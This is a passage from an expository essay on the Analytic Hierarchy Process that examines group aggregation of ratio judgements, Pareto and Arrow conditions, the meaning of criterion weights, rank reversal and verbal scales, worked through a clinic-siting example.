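Replacing every judgement by its reciprocal turns the power mean with exponent γ into the reciprocal of the original judgements' power mean with exponent −γ. Reciprocity therefore requires the original judgements' power means with exponents γ and −γ to be equal. A power mean gets strictly larger as its exponent rises, unless all the judgements are equal, so no power mean with a nonzero exponent can meet this condition, and only the geometric mean remains.

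Unanimity, homogeneity and reciprocity are hard to reject for ratio judgements. Separability is easier to reject, since it implies that any change in one person's answer must change the result. The median of an odd number of judgements satisfies the first three conditions but not separability, because it stays the same when the largest judgement grows. A committee that wants to ignore extreme answers could reasonably reject separability and use the median.

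Barzilai and Golany (1991), in *An Axiomatic Framework for Aggregating Weights and Weight-Ratio Matrices*, also show that merging consistent matrices with the geometric mean always produces a consistent matrix, whereas the arithmetic mean may not. For a single set of items, AIJ and AIP give the same weights if the committee derives weights by the row geometric mean method and uses geometric means to combine them in AIP. The results can differ when the committee combines several levels of the hierarchy.

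### When a group overrules all its members

The Pareto principle comes from social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into decisions. It requires the group to rank A above B if every member prefers A to B, and few people dispute it. Ramanathan and Ganesh (1994), in *Group preference aggregation methods employed in AHP*, showed with counterexamples that AIJ can violate this principle. This was a problem because AIJ with the geometric mean was the most common way of using AHP in groups.

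Their example had five criteria and three alternatives. Forman and Peniwati later built a simpler one, with three equally important criteria and two alternatives, A1 and A2. The table shows how many times better each member judges A1 to be than A2:

| | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First criterion | 1/2 | 1/2 | 99 | 2.91 |
| Second criterion | 1/2 | 99 | 1/2 | 2.91 |
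| Third criterion | 1/9 | 1/9 | 1/9 | 1/9 |
| **Score of A1** | **0.256** | **0.474** | **0.474** | **0.530** |

Member 2's score for A1, for example, is (0.333 + 0.99 + 0.1)/3 = 0.474. All three members prefer A2. But the geometric mean of 1/2, 1/2 and 99 is 2.91, which gives A1 a share of 0.745 on each of the first two criteria. The group's score for A1 is (0.745 + 0.745 + 0.1)/3 = 0.530, so the group ranks A1 above A2.

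This happens because a 99 adds little more to a member's own score than a 9 would, since shares cannot exceed 1, but the merged judgement has no such limit. A single 99 there easily outweighs two judgements of 1/2.

Forman and Peniwati call such cases pathological and explain that they went beyond the nine-point scale to emphasise the effect of extreme judgements. But the effect also occurs within the scale. Suppose a group has only two members. One judges A1 against A2 as 1, 7 and 1/9 on the three criteria, and the other judges 7, 1 and 1/9. Each member's score for A1 is 0.492, so both narrowly prefer A2. Their merged judgements are 2.65, 2.65 and 1/9, and A1 wins with 0.517.

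In a case study on cleaner and more efficient transport for Delhi, *Application of Analytic Hierarchy Process to Prioritize Urban Transport Options*, Yedla and Shrestha (2007) found that merging judgements with the geometric mean violated the Pareto principle, and that an arithmetic mean of the members' priorities deviated least from the group consensus. The violation is more informative than the small deviation, which is weak evidence for the arithmetic mean because an average of the members' priorities is bound to lie near them.

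Ramanathan and Ganesh recommend AIP with a weighted arithmetic mean. This method satisfies the Pareto principle, because if every member gives A2 a higher score than A1, A2's average must be higher too. Forman and Peniwati point out that a geometric mean of the scores works just as well. In their example, A1 gets 0.401 with the arithmetic mean and 0.395 with the geometric mean, so A2 wins as it should. They see advantages in both, since people are more used to the arithmetic mean, while the geometric mean reflects the fact that priorities are ratios.

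However, they deny that the Pareto principle always applies. If the members must put aside their own preferences for the good of an organisation, they pool their judgements and the group becomes "a new 'individual' and behaves like one". Nobody then computes a score for each member, so there are no individual results for the group to contradict. If the members act for themselves and have different values, the principle applies and the group should use AIP. Peniwati (1999), in *An Unifying Theory for Social Choice and Synergitic Group Decision Making*, also treats combining the views of a population and those of a team as fundamentally different tasks.

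This reply is more convincing when the judgements are about facts. Suppose member 2 knows that A1 has a great advantage under the second criterion, and member 3 knows that it has one under the first. Neither advantage is enough by itself to make A1 the better choice, but the two together may be. A team that shares its knowledge can therefore have good reason to choose an alternative that every member would have rejected alone. If the 99s express only personal taste, the members have no knowledge to share, and it is hard to see why three people who all want A2 should get A1.

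The reply also leaves the group to decide what kind of group it is. Forman and Peniwati report that Saaty advises using AIP for experts and AIJ for beginners. His rule depends on the members' knowledge, while theirs depends mainly on whether the members share a purpose. The two rules conflict for a team of experts who work towards a common goal. The clinic committee has a common goal too, but its members also represent different interests, so neither rule determines which method it should use. It can at least compute both results, and a difference between them would be worth discussing.

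### Does multiplying solve the problem?

Van den Honert and Lootsma (1997), in *Group preference aggregation in the multiplicative AHP*, blame the violation on how Ramanathan and Ganesh modelled the group's decision, and question whether the Pareto principle is a legitimate requirement. They also propose a procedure based on geometric means and show that it satisfies all the social choice axioms under discussion. This procedure belongs to multiplicative AHP, which uses multiplicative synthesis.

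If all members give the criteria the same weights, the group's overall ratio of A1 to A2 is the geometric mean of the members' overall ratios, because every step is a multiplication. So if A2 scores higher than A1 for every member, it also does for the group.

Multiplying also changes what the members prefer. In Forman and Peniwati's example, member 2's overall ratio of A1 to A2 is the cube root of 1/2 × 99 × 1/9, or 1.77. Member 2 now prefers A1, as does member 3. Only member 1 still prefers A2, so there is no unanimous preference for the group to violate. The group's ratio is 0.98, so A2 wins narrowly even though two of the three members prefer A1.

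The proof depends on the shared weights. Ramanathan's formula for multiplicative AHP gives every member a separate power but uses one set of criterion weights for the whole group. Real committees often disagree about the criteria more than about anything else. Suppose two members have to choose between A and B on two criteria:

| | Member 1 | Member 2 | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of first criterion | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
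| Weight of second criterion | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| A against B on first criterion | 2 | 1/9 | 0.47 |
| A against B on second criterion | 1/9 | 2 | 0.47 |
| **A against B overall** | **1.50** | **1.50** | **0.47** |

Member 1 considers the first criterion 9 times as important as the second, and member 2 considers it 1/9 as important, so aggregation of individual judgements (AIJ) gives the two criteria equal weight. Both members think A is 1.5 times as good as B, but A's AIJ score is less than half of B's, even though AIJ multiplies at every stage and all the judgements lie within the nine-point scale. Each member prefers A because it is better on the criterion that member considers more important. AIJ loses this connection because it merges the members' weights separately from their ratings.

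Additive synthesis has the same problem. It gives A a score of 0.61 from each member's judgements but 0.32 from the group's. Forman and Peniwati also mention averaging the members' priorities for each set of items before combining the levels, but this too ranks B first. The group can avoid the problem by computing each member's overall ratio with that member's own weights and then taking the geometric mean, which gives 1.5. But this is AIP, so multiplying does not fix AIJ when the members weigh the criteria differently.

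Saaty rejects multiplicative synthesis. His most serious objection is that it does not extend to his later network method, in which criteria and alternatives can influence one another.

### How much should each member count?

So far every member has counted equally. Saaty thinks people who know more should have more influence, and he would also give more weight to the opinions of the powerful. Aczél and Claudi Alsina extended the 1983 theorem to this case by allowing a different function g for each person. The weighted geometric mean is then the only rule that meets the conditions. It raises each judgement to the power of the person's weight and multiplies the results.

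Suppose the finance officer gets a weight of 1/2 and the doctor and the planner get 1/4 each. Their judgements of cost against access were 3, 1/4 and 1, so the merged judgement is 3^(1/2) × (1/4)^(1/4) × 1 = 1.22. With equal weights it was 0.91, so the officer's extra weight makes cost more important than access. Saaty explains the weights as copies of a judge, so the result is the same as if the committee had four members and two of them gave the officer's answers.

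Andrecut (2014), in *Decision Making via AHP*, derives the same rule using the statistical method that gives the row geometric mean, except that each expert's squared errors count in proportion to that expert's weight. The solution is a weighted geometric mean of the experts' rows.

None of this determines the weights. Saaty suggests building another hierarchy to evaluate the members, with criteria such as expertise, experience, past performance, persuasive ability and effort on the problem. Somebody has to make the judgements in that hierarchy. If the health authority's director makes them, the committee has a superior who could perhaps have chosen the site as well. If the members make them, they must combine their judgements about one another. To do that, they again need to know how much each member should count, and a third hierarchy would raise the same question.

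Ramanathan and Ganesh found an ingenious way to stop the regress. Every member divides a total weight of 1 among all the members, and the answers become the columns of a matrix M:

| Weight given to | By the officer | By the doctor | By the planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance officer | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Doctor | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Planner | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Averaging the columns of M using the members' true weights, w, gives Mw. Ramanathan and Ganesh require this average to equal the weights themselves, so Mw = w and w is an eigenvector of M. In this example, the weights are 0.321 for the officer, 0.429 for the doctor and 0.25 for the planner. For the officer's row, 0.5 × 0.321 + 0.2 × 0.429 + 0.3 × 0.25 gives 0.321. There is always exactly one solution because all the entries of M are positive and each column adds up to 1.

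Forman and Peniwati object that the method assumes a member deserves the same influence over the choice of weights as over the choice of site. The doctor may know a lot about how patients travel but very little about how well colleagues judge building land. The example also shows that members may give themselves generous weights, and the equation gives the same result whether they do so from self-interest or justified confidence. Equal weights, which Forman and Peniwati mention as a possibility, also end the regress. Choosing them is still a judgement about the members, but it is easy to explain.

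### Do ratio judgements escape Arrow's theorem?

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the problem with group preferences extends beyond any particular rule for combining them. Suppose there is a third clinic site, Z. The officer ranks the sites X, Y, Z, the doctor ranks them Y, Z, X, and the planner ranks them Z, X, Y. Two of the three members prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. A majority vote on each pair therefore produces a cycle, with no best site.

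Arrow showed that with three or more alternatives, no rule for combining rankings can meet all of a short list of conditions, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014). The rule must handle any combination of individual rankings and always produce a group ranking. It must respect the Pareto principle, and no member may be a dictator whose preferences always prevail. The group's ranking of two alternatives may depend only on how the members rank those two, which is called the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

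Saaty maintains that Arrow's impossibility result no longer holds when people give ratio judgements instead of rankings. Saaty and Peniwati, in *Group Decision Making*, argue that a person prefers a sunny day to a gloomy one by a lot, and that Arrow's approach discards the strength of that preference. Peniwati (1996), in *The Analytic Hierarchy Process: The Possibility Theorem for Group Decision Making*, offers a proof that AHP can satisfy all of Arrow's conditions.

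If each member rates the first, second and third choice in the ratio 4 : 2 : 1, the officer's ratings of X, Y and Z are 4, 2 and 1, the doctor's are 1, 4 and 2, and the planner's are 2, 1 and 4. Each site's ratings multiply to 8, so the three sites tie. If the officer feels more strongly and rates the sites 9, 3 and 1, the products are 18, 12 and 8, and the group ranks them X, Y, Z. The group's ranking cannot be circular because each site has a single product, and numbers can always be put in order. If everyone prefers X to Y, X has the larger product. The group's ratio of X to Y depends only on the members' ratios for those two sites, not on Z.

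This is a gain, since the committee gets an order where majority voting gives none. But it does not refute Arrow's theorem, although Peniwati concludes that it "does not hold" for such preferences. When the officer's ratings changed from 4 : 2 : 1 to 9 : 3 : 1, the officer's ranking stayed the same, but the group's result changed from a tie to a win for X. This violates Arrow's independence condition. Peniwati's version requires only that the group's preference stay the same when the members' ratios stay the same, so her result concerns a weaker condition and uses more information than rankings alone.

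Peniwati's proof also covers only one criterion at a time. When the committee combines several criteria by additive synthesis, AIJ can violate the Pareto principle. Forman and Peniwati gave an example of this at the same 1996 conference where Peniwati presented the proof.

AIP with an arithmetic mean satisfies the Pareto principle. Ramanathan and Ganesh found that it violates only one axiom, independence. Suppose one member thinks A is 3 times as good as B, and another thinks B is 4 times as good as A. Their priorities for A are 0.75 and 0.2, so the average priorities are 0.475 for A and 0.525 for B, and B ranks first. Then a third alternative, C, is added. The first member rates A, B and C in the ratio 6 : 2 : 1, and the second rates them 1 : 4 : 8. Neither member has changed the ratio of A to B, but the average priorities are now 0.372 for A, 0.265 for B and 0.363 for C. B falls from first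 place to last because more than half of the second member's total priority goes to C, which leaves less for B. The geometric mean keeps B ahead of A in both cases.

This way of avoiding Arrow's impossibility result also assumes that the strengths of different people's preferences can be compared. Arrow used only rankings because he saw no sense in adding one person's satisfaction to another's. The encyclopedia explains that Amartya Sen later showed that measuring how strongly each person prefers things does not avoid an impossibility unless those strengths can also be compared between people.

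AHP avoids part of this problem. Sen's result concerns utilities with no natural zero, like temperatures in Celsius, whereas AHP treats priorities as positive numbers with meaningful ratios. For this kind of measurement, Tsui and Weymark (1997), in *Social welfare orderings for ratio-scale measurable utilities*, proved that if all the numbers are positive, a continuous group ordering that respects the Pareto principle must come from multiplying people's utilities, each raised to some power. This gives the same ordering as a weighted geometric mean. Multiplying all of one person's numbers by ten doesn't change the ordering, since the factor of ten cancels out of every comparison. If the numbers can also be negative, as they might be for options that do harm, the only ordering that meets these conditions is a dictatorship.

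However, the geometric mean treats both members fairly only if "3 times as good" expresses the same strength of preference for each of them. Suppose the officer and the doctor feel equally strongly about two sites but in opposite directions. The officer says that X is 3 times as good as Y, while the doctor, who tends to use larger numbers, says that Y is 9 times as good as X. The merged ratio of X to Y is the square root of 3 × 1/9, or 0.58, so Y wins. Because 9 is the square of 3, the doctor's use of larger numbers has the same effect as doubling the doctor's weight.

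Voting with grades such as "good" and "poor" is another way around Arrow's theorem, but it has a similar difficulty. A group can rank alternatives by their median grade and satisfy all of Arrow's conditions in a form adapted to grades. This relies on people sharing a common language of grades. If they may have very different thresholds for calling something "good", a result closely related to Arrow's impossibility theorem applies, according to the encyclopedia. AHP's verbal labels carry the same risk, since one member may say "strong" where another would say "moderate".

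## What does it mean to call one criterion three times as important as another?

Committee members may attach different ratios to the word "strong", and may also understand the question differently. The finance officer judged cost to be 3 times as important as access, although nobody had said how much money or travelling time was at stake.

Suppose the land at Y costs $4 million, and the average patient needs 20 minutes to reach X and 40 to reach Y. If the land at X costs 1 per cent more, choosing Y saves only $40,000 and makes the average patient travel 20 minutes longer. If it costs 50 per cent more, choosing Y saves $2 million. An officer thinking about these two sites would call cost unimportant in the first case and very important in the second, while an officer thinking about public spending in general might answer "3 times" in both. The standard AHP question allows either reading.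 When a family compares houses, Saaty asks which of two criteria it considers more important for its overall satisfaction with the house, without mentioning prices or distances.

### Weights as exchange rates

Multi-attribute value theory, a rival approach to decisions with several criteria, gives weights a definite meaning. It scores each alternative a on each criterion from 0, for the worst level in a stated range, to 1, for the best. The overall value is

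V(a) = k₁v₁(a) + k₂v₂(a) + … + kₙvₙ(a),

where the v's are the scores and the k's are the weights, which sum to 1. Moving from the worst level to the best on one criterion raises V by exactly that criterion's weight. The ratio of two weights is therefore an exchange rate between two ranges. Weights of 0.75 for cost and 0.25 for access mean that saving $2 million is worth 3 times as much as cutting the journey from 40 minutes to 20.

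On these two criteria alone, Y scores 1 for cost and 0 for access, X scores the reverse, and Y wins by 0.75 to 0.25. If the price gap shrinks to $40,000, Y still has the lowest price and X the highest, so the scores stay the same. With the old weights, Y would win by the same margin even though it saves only a fiftieth as much money. If every dollar is worth the same, the saving is now worth only 3/50, or 0.06, times as much as the shorter journey, so the weights should change to 0.057 for cost and 0.943 for access.

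Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa, who wrote a standard textbook on the theory, therefore deny that a criterion weighted 0.75 is three times as important as one weighted 0.25, or even that it is more important. Saaty quotes this denial in *Rank and the Controversy About the Axioms of Utility Theory* as a weakness of their approach.

If the prices of the two sites differ by 1 per cent, the officer will judge them about equal on cost. Each site then gets a share of about 1/2, and cost hardly affects the result, whatever its weight. This is an advantage of AHP over methods that stretch every gap to the full length of a scale. But an officer who has the actual prices in mind may also give cost a lower weight because the gap is small, which counts the same fact twice.

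The shares also depend on what the committee includes under cost. Suppose the building costs $20 million at either site. If cost covers only the land, the prices are $6 million for X and $4 million for Y, so X gets a share of 0.4 and Y gets 0.6 if the officer's judgement follows the prices. With the building included, the prices are $26 million and $24 million, and the shares are 0.48 and 0.52. Choosing Y saves $2 million either way, but the gap between the shares shrinks from 0.2 to 0.04. For the saving to have the same effect on the result, the committee would have to judge cost 15 times as important as access instead of 3 times.

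Because additive synthesis uses shares, the scores are correct only if the weights are proportional to the total values under the criteria. Saaty's example with dollars meets this condition because he took the weights from the dollar totals. The clinic committee has no common unit for such totals, and few people who call cost "3 times as important" are likely to be thinking of totals.

### Asking about differences

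Salo and Hämäläinen (1996), in *On the Measurement of Preferences in the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, propose keeping ratio judgements but applying them to differences in value between alternatives. The officer would judge how many times as valuable it is to reduce the price from $6 million to $4 million as to reduce travel from 40 minutes to 20. The cost of the building no longer matters, because going from $26 million to $24 million is the same improvement. The officer would judge the sites in the same way. With a third site at $5 million, the officer would compare the step from $6 million to $4 million with the step from $6 million to $5 million.

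Rewording AHP's questions in this way makes it a variant of multi-attribute value measurement. Salo and Hämäläinen admit that it is unclear how closely people's intuitive answers to the standard questions already match this interpretation.

Swing weighting is a practical way of asking about differences. For the clinic it could go like this:

1. The officer imagines a site that is as bad as either real site on every criterion, with a price of $6 million, a 40-minute journey and no room to expand.
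2. The officer chooses the one improvement, from worst to best, that would be most valuable. Here it is the lower price, which gets 100 points.
3. The officer rates the other improvements against it, giving 40 points to the shorter journey and 20 to the room to expand.
4. Dividing by the total of 160 gives weights of 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125.

If X cost only $4.04 million, the officer would give the journey 100 points, room 50 and cost 5. The weight of cost would then be 0.03. People who use this procedure know what they are weighing, but it doesn't guarantee good answers, since people often adjust their weights too little when a range changes.

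Hayashi (1999), in *Rethinking Weight Elicitation for Analytic Hierarchies*, recommends swing weighting and similar techniques, and adds a rule for larger hierarchies. A broad criterion such as "cost" has no range of its own if it covers both the land price and running costs, so Hayashi compares the criteria at the lowest level of the hierarchy, even across different branches, and gives each broader criterion the sum of the weights below it. This works only if somebody can describe each criterion's levels, and Hayashi makes an exception for criteria too subjective to have a reasonable scale.

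### Saaty's defence of importance

Saaty sees no need for ranges. He argues that a value theorist must assign numbers or descriptions to levels of political skill before deciding which of two people is the better politician, whereas someone using AHP compares the two people directly. He also regards the weights in value theory as only scaling constants, which leave out what people mean by importance. Saaty, Vargas and Whitaker (2009), in *Addressing with Brevity Criticisms of the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, add that some attributes have mattered for so long that they have become important independently of any particular alternative.

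People do mean something when they call one criterion more important than another. A health authority may care more about access than about the look of its buildings before it has seen any sites. But that preference does not determine how many minutes of travel are worth a given sum of money, which the calculation requires. Saaty's reply makes a good case that judgements of importance are meaningful, but a weaker one for using them as multipliers.

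The difference matters when the alternatives are equal on some criterion. In the larger clinic hierarchy, the officer's weights were 0.486 for the land price and 0.162 for running costs. Suppose running costs are the same at both sites, and the officer still judges X half as good as Y on the land price. X wins by 0.518 to 0.482. If the committee drops running costs because they make no difference, the land price gets the whole weight of cost, and Y wins by 0.509 to 0.491, as in the original calculation.

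*Explaining and Rectifying AHP Reversals* (2004) credits Finan and Hurley with discovering this kind of reversal two years earlier. Saaty and his colleagues attribute it to the rescaling of the remaining weights and advise users to keep the criterion. But a committee with the same opinions that had not thought to list running costs would have chosen Y. A question about ranges would avoid this, since running costs have a range of zero and would get no weight.

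### How a copy can change the winner

The best-known objection to AHP comes from Belton and Gear (1983), in *On a short-coming of Saaty's method of analytic hierarchies*. Their example has three equally important criteria and three alternatives, A, B and C. The judgements are perfectly consistent, so the table can show them as points. D is an exact copy of B that joins later:

| | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Score without D | Score with D |
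|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 9 | 8 | 0.45 | **0.37** |
| B | 9 | 1 | 9 | **0.47** | 0.29 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| D | 9 | 1 | 9 | – | 0.29 |
| Total without D | 11 | 11 | 18 | | |
| Total with D | 20 | 12 | 27 | | |

Without D, B's score is (9/11 + 1/11 + 9/18)/3 = 0.47, and B comes first. Adding D lowers it to (9/20 + 1/12 + 9/27)/3 = 0.29, and A comes first. This rank reversal happens even though nobody has changed a judgement about A, B or the criteria.

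Before D joins, the points on criterion 1 total 11, and so do the points on criterion 2. A point on either criterion therefore adds 1/3 × 1/11 = 0.030 to an alternative's score. B's 8-point lead over A on criterion 1 cancels A's 8-point lead on criterion 2, so B wins because of its one extra point on criterion 3.

D adds 9 points to the total for criterion 1 but only 1 point to the total for criterion 2. A point on criterion 1 is now worth 0.017, while a point on criterion 2 is worth 0.028, so A's lead on criterion 2 outweighs B's leads on the other two. The exchange rate between criteria 1 and 2 has changed from 1 to 0.6 because the method rescales the shares to sum to 1 while the weights stay at 1/3. Salo and Hämäläinen (1997) also trace rank reversal to this rescaling, and show that the matrix technique of Saaty's later network method does not eliminate such reversals.

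### Dyer against Saaty

In *Remarks on the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, Dyer (1990) concludes that AHP produces arbitrary rankings. He blames the principle of hierarchic composition, the assumption that people can weight the higher levels of a hierarchy without considering the lower ones. In Belton and Gear's example, this principle keeps the criteria equally important whatever the alternatives are. Dyer found that virtually all published examples of using AHP to choose among alternatives relied on this principle.

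His remedy is to combine AHP with multi-attribute utility theory, which extends value theory to uncertain outcomes. He suggests that one can still derive the criterion weights from pairwise comparisons, but must check that the weights and the scores of the alternatives refer to the same ranges.

Saaty (1990) replied in the same issue of *Management Science* with *An Exposition of the AHP*. In his paper on the controversy, he says he doesn't know what Dyer means by "arbitrary". He also calls the remedy strange because it combines ratio scales for the criteria with interval scales for the alternatives. On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, only differences are meaningful, and Saaty points out that multiplying two such scales gives no well-defined result. That is true, but value theory multiplies an interval scale by a positive weight, which produces another interval scale. The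 weights are ratios of value differences, which have a natural zero.

Saaty also compares rank reversal to linear programming, where adding a variable can change the best solution. In his example, one unit of a resource earns 1 if spent on the first activity and 2 if spent on the second, so the second gets the whole unit. If a third activity that earns more than 2 is added, it gets the whole unit instead, but the second activity is still better than the first. In Belton and Gear's example, however, adding an alternative reverses the order of two that were already there.

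His practical evidence is an exercise at a meeting in Porto, where four groups had less than two hours to rank 19 toasters. Only the AHP group finished, and four of its top five toasters were also in the top five of the consumer magazine *Which?*. This suggests the method is usable and its rankings are far from random. But the exercise did not test Dyer's complaint that a ranking can depend on which other alternatives are on the list.

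### What the repairs cover

One repair is the ideal mode, which divides each alternative's priority under a criterion by that of the best alternative, so the best gets 1. In Belton and Gear's example, A scores (1/9 + 1 + 8/9)/3 = 0.667 and B scores (1 + 1/9 + 1)/3 = 0.704. Adding D changes neither score, because D is no better than B on any criterion. Existing scores change only if a new alternative beats the best existing one on some criterion.

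Suppose the newcomer is E, which is twice as good as B on criterion 1 and as poor as C on the other two. E becomes the new ideal on criterion 1, so B's score there falls to 1/2. A now leads with 0.648, followed by B with 0.537 and E with 0.407. Saaty and his colleagues avoid this reversal by keeping the ideals of the original set and letting newcomers score above 1. E then gets 2 on criterion 1 and 0.741 overall, which puts it first, and B stays ahead of A. But E's rank now depends on when it was added, because it would have come third if it had been on the list from the start.

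Another way to protect the ranking is to rate each alternative separately against fixed grades such as "excellent" or "average". Saaty recommends this for people who have enough experience to set standards in advance, for instance when they evaluate employees or applicants.

Multiplicative synthesis uses no totals or ideals. The ratio of B to A is the cube root of 9 × 1/9 × 9/8, or 1.04, and adding or removing any other alternative does not change it, provided that the criterion weights and the existing ratios stay the same. If the judgements are inconsistent, however, comparisons with a new alternative can change the priorities of the old ones even under a single criterion.

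Multiplying also gives weights a definite meaning that does not depend on ranges. *A Model for the Relative Importance of the Criteria* (1996) defines relative importance as the rate at which relative gains on one criterion make up for relative losses on another. If cost is 3 times as important as access, a 1 per cent improvement in cost makes up for a loss of about 3 per cent in access. But percentages need a meaningful zero. One per cent of the land price is much less than 1 per cent of the combined price of land and building, so the committee would still have to define what cost includes.

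Saaty and his colleagues reject multiplicative synthesis as absurd because a small priority raised to a small power can exceed a larger priority raised to a larger power. For example, 0.2 to the power 0.1 is 0.85, while 0.3 to the power 0.9 is 0.34. This objection fails because the method never ranks these factors against each other. It uses only the ratios between alternatives under the same criterion, and a factor close to 1 means that the criterion has little influence. Saaty's example with dollars is a better objection.

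The repair closest to Dyer's argument is to change the weights whenever the totals change. Peng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Discussion for the Belton-Gear Normalization of Analytic Hierarchy Process*, describe such a rule, which adjusts the ratios among the criteria so that each alternative's weighted shares keep their old proportions. When D joins Belton and Gear's example, the weights change from 1/3 each to 0.412, 0.247 and 0.340. B and D then each score 0.320 and A scores 0.307, so the ratio of B to A stays at 1.04.

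Range-based weights work similarly. If the committee fixes the ranges in advance, new sites within them cannot affect the order of the old ones. If a new site lies outside a range and the committee stretches the scale without revising the weights, rank reversals can occur in value theory too.

These repairs preserve the original order, but they do not show that the original weights were right. If committee members never considered what a point on criterion 1 was worth compared with a point on criterion 2, keeping the ranking stable does not correct that mistake.

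### When a reversal is reasonable

Saaty thinks some reversals ought to happen. In one example, which he takes from Corbin and Marley, a woman finds two hats in a shop and slightly prefers hat A to hat B. The sales clerk then brings out another hat exactly like A. She buys B, because she does not want to meet someone wearing the same hat. With weights of 0.4 for style and 0.6 for rareness, AHP gives A 0.6 and B 0.4 before the copy appears, and about 0.25 and 0.51 afterwards.

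Her choice is reasonable, but her case differs from Belton and Gear's because hat A has become less rare, and Saaty changes the judgement of A against B on rareness from 1 to 1/6. Any method that counts rareness as a criterion could produce the same result.

In a similar story from Luce and Raiffa, a man in an unfamiliar restaurant orders salmon instead of steak. When he hears that the kitchen also serves snails and frogs' legs, he switches to steak. He detests both dishes, but he takes them as a sign that the restaurant is good and the steak is worth the risk.

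An example by Ernest Forman comes closer to supporting reversals when no judgement about the old alternatives has changed. Susan is better than Jack at everything except computing, but a company badly needs computing skills and so values Jack more. It then hires John, who also has these skills, though he is not as good as Jack. Although neither Susan nor Jack has changed, Susan is now worth more to the company than Jack, because John has met part of the need that made Jack valuable. Here it makes sense to divide a fixed weight among the alternatives, because the company employs all three people and its need for computing is limited.

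The clinic committee will build on only one site. If a third cheap site is added to the list, the money saved by choosing Y still buys just as much, so the addition is no reason to care less about Y's low price. Saaty and his colleagues make a similar distinction, using shares that sum to 1 when it matters that the chosen alternative is unique and the ideal mode when it does not. *Some Comments on Saaty's AHP* also argues that rank reversal does not by itself invalidate the method, but that users must identify when the method is suitable. A committee should do this before it sees the scores, or its members can choose whichever mode favours their site.

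Saaty also gives an example from marketing, in which shoppers who find a $300 product too expensive next to a $150 one may prefer it once a similar $1,000 product is added. But this describes how people choose, and a committee may want its decision method to guard against such effects. Hayashi also reports that there is no evidence that the reversals produced by AHP correspond to those observed in people's behaviour.

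### One question, several meanings

Members of a group may also interpret the same question differently. Suppose the officer and the doctor agree that saving $2 million is worth 3 times as much as cutting the journey by 20 minutes. The two sites being compared differ in price by $40,000. The officer thinks of the sums usually at stake in such purchases and answers 3. The doctor thinks of the two actual sites, for which the right ratio is 0.06, and gives the lowest answer on the nine-point scale, 1/9. The committee records a sharp disagreement although the two agree, and the geometric mean of their answers, 0.58, is not the right ratio under either interpretation.

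Two members can also give the same answer while valuing money differently. The officer and the doctor may both answer 3, the officer with $2 million in mind and the doctor with $40,000. Compared with travelling time, the doctor then values each dollar 50 times as highly as the officer does. A consistency check cannot detect this, since each member's own judgements may be perfectly consistent. Computing each member's result separately does not help either, because the formula still gives both answers the same meaning.

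Hämäläinen (1999), in *We Need to Clarify the Meaning of Weights*, asks whether stakeholders and citizens understand weights in the same way. This matters in areas such as environmental policy, where decision makers may cite the weights to explain and justify their decisions. Hämäläinen notes that different versions of AHP can produce different weights, and wants every published application to explain which version it used and how.

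The clinic committee can avoid much of the confusion by writing the prices, journey times and building areas next to each question before anyone answers. If the officer and the doctor still give different numbers for the same $2 million and 20 minutes, they have a real disagreement to discuss.

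## Can people express their preferences accurately as ratios?

Even if the clinic committee writes the prices and journey times next to each question, so that everyone understands the questions in the same way, the finance officer's answer may still differ from the ratio the officer has in mind. If the officer answers in words, the software converts "strongly" to 5, whatever the officer meant by it. If the officer answers in numbers, the officer can choose from only a few, none above 9. An officer who could write down any number might still have a distorted sense of ratios, and regularly report a ratio of 7 as 5.

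### What people mean by "strongly"

Pöyhönen, Hämäläinen and Salo (1997), in *An Experiment on the Numerical Modelling of Verbal Ratio Statements*, asked people to turn words into quantities. Participants saw a phrase such as "moderately larger" and adjusted the heights of two bars until one was moderately larger than the other. Ahmed and Kilic (2022), in *A Basic Algorithm for Generating Individualized Numerical Scale (BAGINS)*, give the results for the 61 participants:

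| Phrase | Number in AHP | Average ratio of the bars | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately larger | 3 | 1.30 | ± 0.24 |
| Strongly larger | 5 | 2.02 | ± 0.52 |
| Very strongly larger | 7 | 3.65 | ± 1.89 |

AHP assigns 5 to "strongly", about two and a half times the average participant's 2.02. If the officer compares only two criteria, 5 gives priorities of 0.83 and 0.17, while 2.02 gives 0.67 and 0.33. The participants also disagreed so much that one person's "very strongly" could mean a smaller ratio than another's "strongly", so no single conversion table can suit everyone.

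In a second task, participants used the phrases to compare the areas of figures with different shapes. Pöyhönen and colleagues found that a phrase's meaning also depends on the set of items a person is comparing. It is therefore risky to apply the bar-height results directly to the clinic, because "strongly more important" may not mean the same ratio as "strongly larger".

Huizingh and Vrolijk (1996), in *A Comparison of Verbal and Numerical Judgements in the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, tested whether such mismatches harm the decision. Their 180 students in Groningen evaluated rooms to rent, which differed in rent, area, location, type of house and facilities. A random half (91 students) made the AHP comparisons in numbers. The other 89 chose phrases, which the researchers converted into the usual numbers. All the students also rated 25 rooms from 0 to 100 and divided 100 points among four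 rooms, so the researchers could compare the AHP results with the students' direct evaluations:

| | Numbers | Phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Top choice predicted, 25 rooms | 49% | 51% |
| Top choice predicted, four rooms | 53% | 47% |
| Correlation of scores, 25 rooms | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Correlation of scores, four rooms | 0.60 | 0.56 |

None of these differences is statistically significant, but with about 90 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest loss of accuracy. Huizingh and Vrolijk conclude that using phrases slightly reduces accuracy, but that this may be acceptable when accuracy is not very important, because phrases are easier and more comfortable to use.

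The experiment did find exaggeration. On all five criteria, the gap between the priorities of the best and worst levels was larger for students who used phrases than for those who used numbers. For location, the gaps were 0.59 and 0.50 respectively. The experiment does not show what number each student attached to a phrase, but the table that converts phrases to numbers is the likely cause of the larger gaps, because the students were randomly assigned to use phrases or numbers.

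Numbers also have a drawback. The students who used them valued rent and area more nearly in proportion to the guilders and square metres. Some may have seen 20 square metres next to 10 and answered 2 without asking whether the larger room was worth twice as much to them.

### Nine uneven steps

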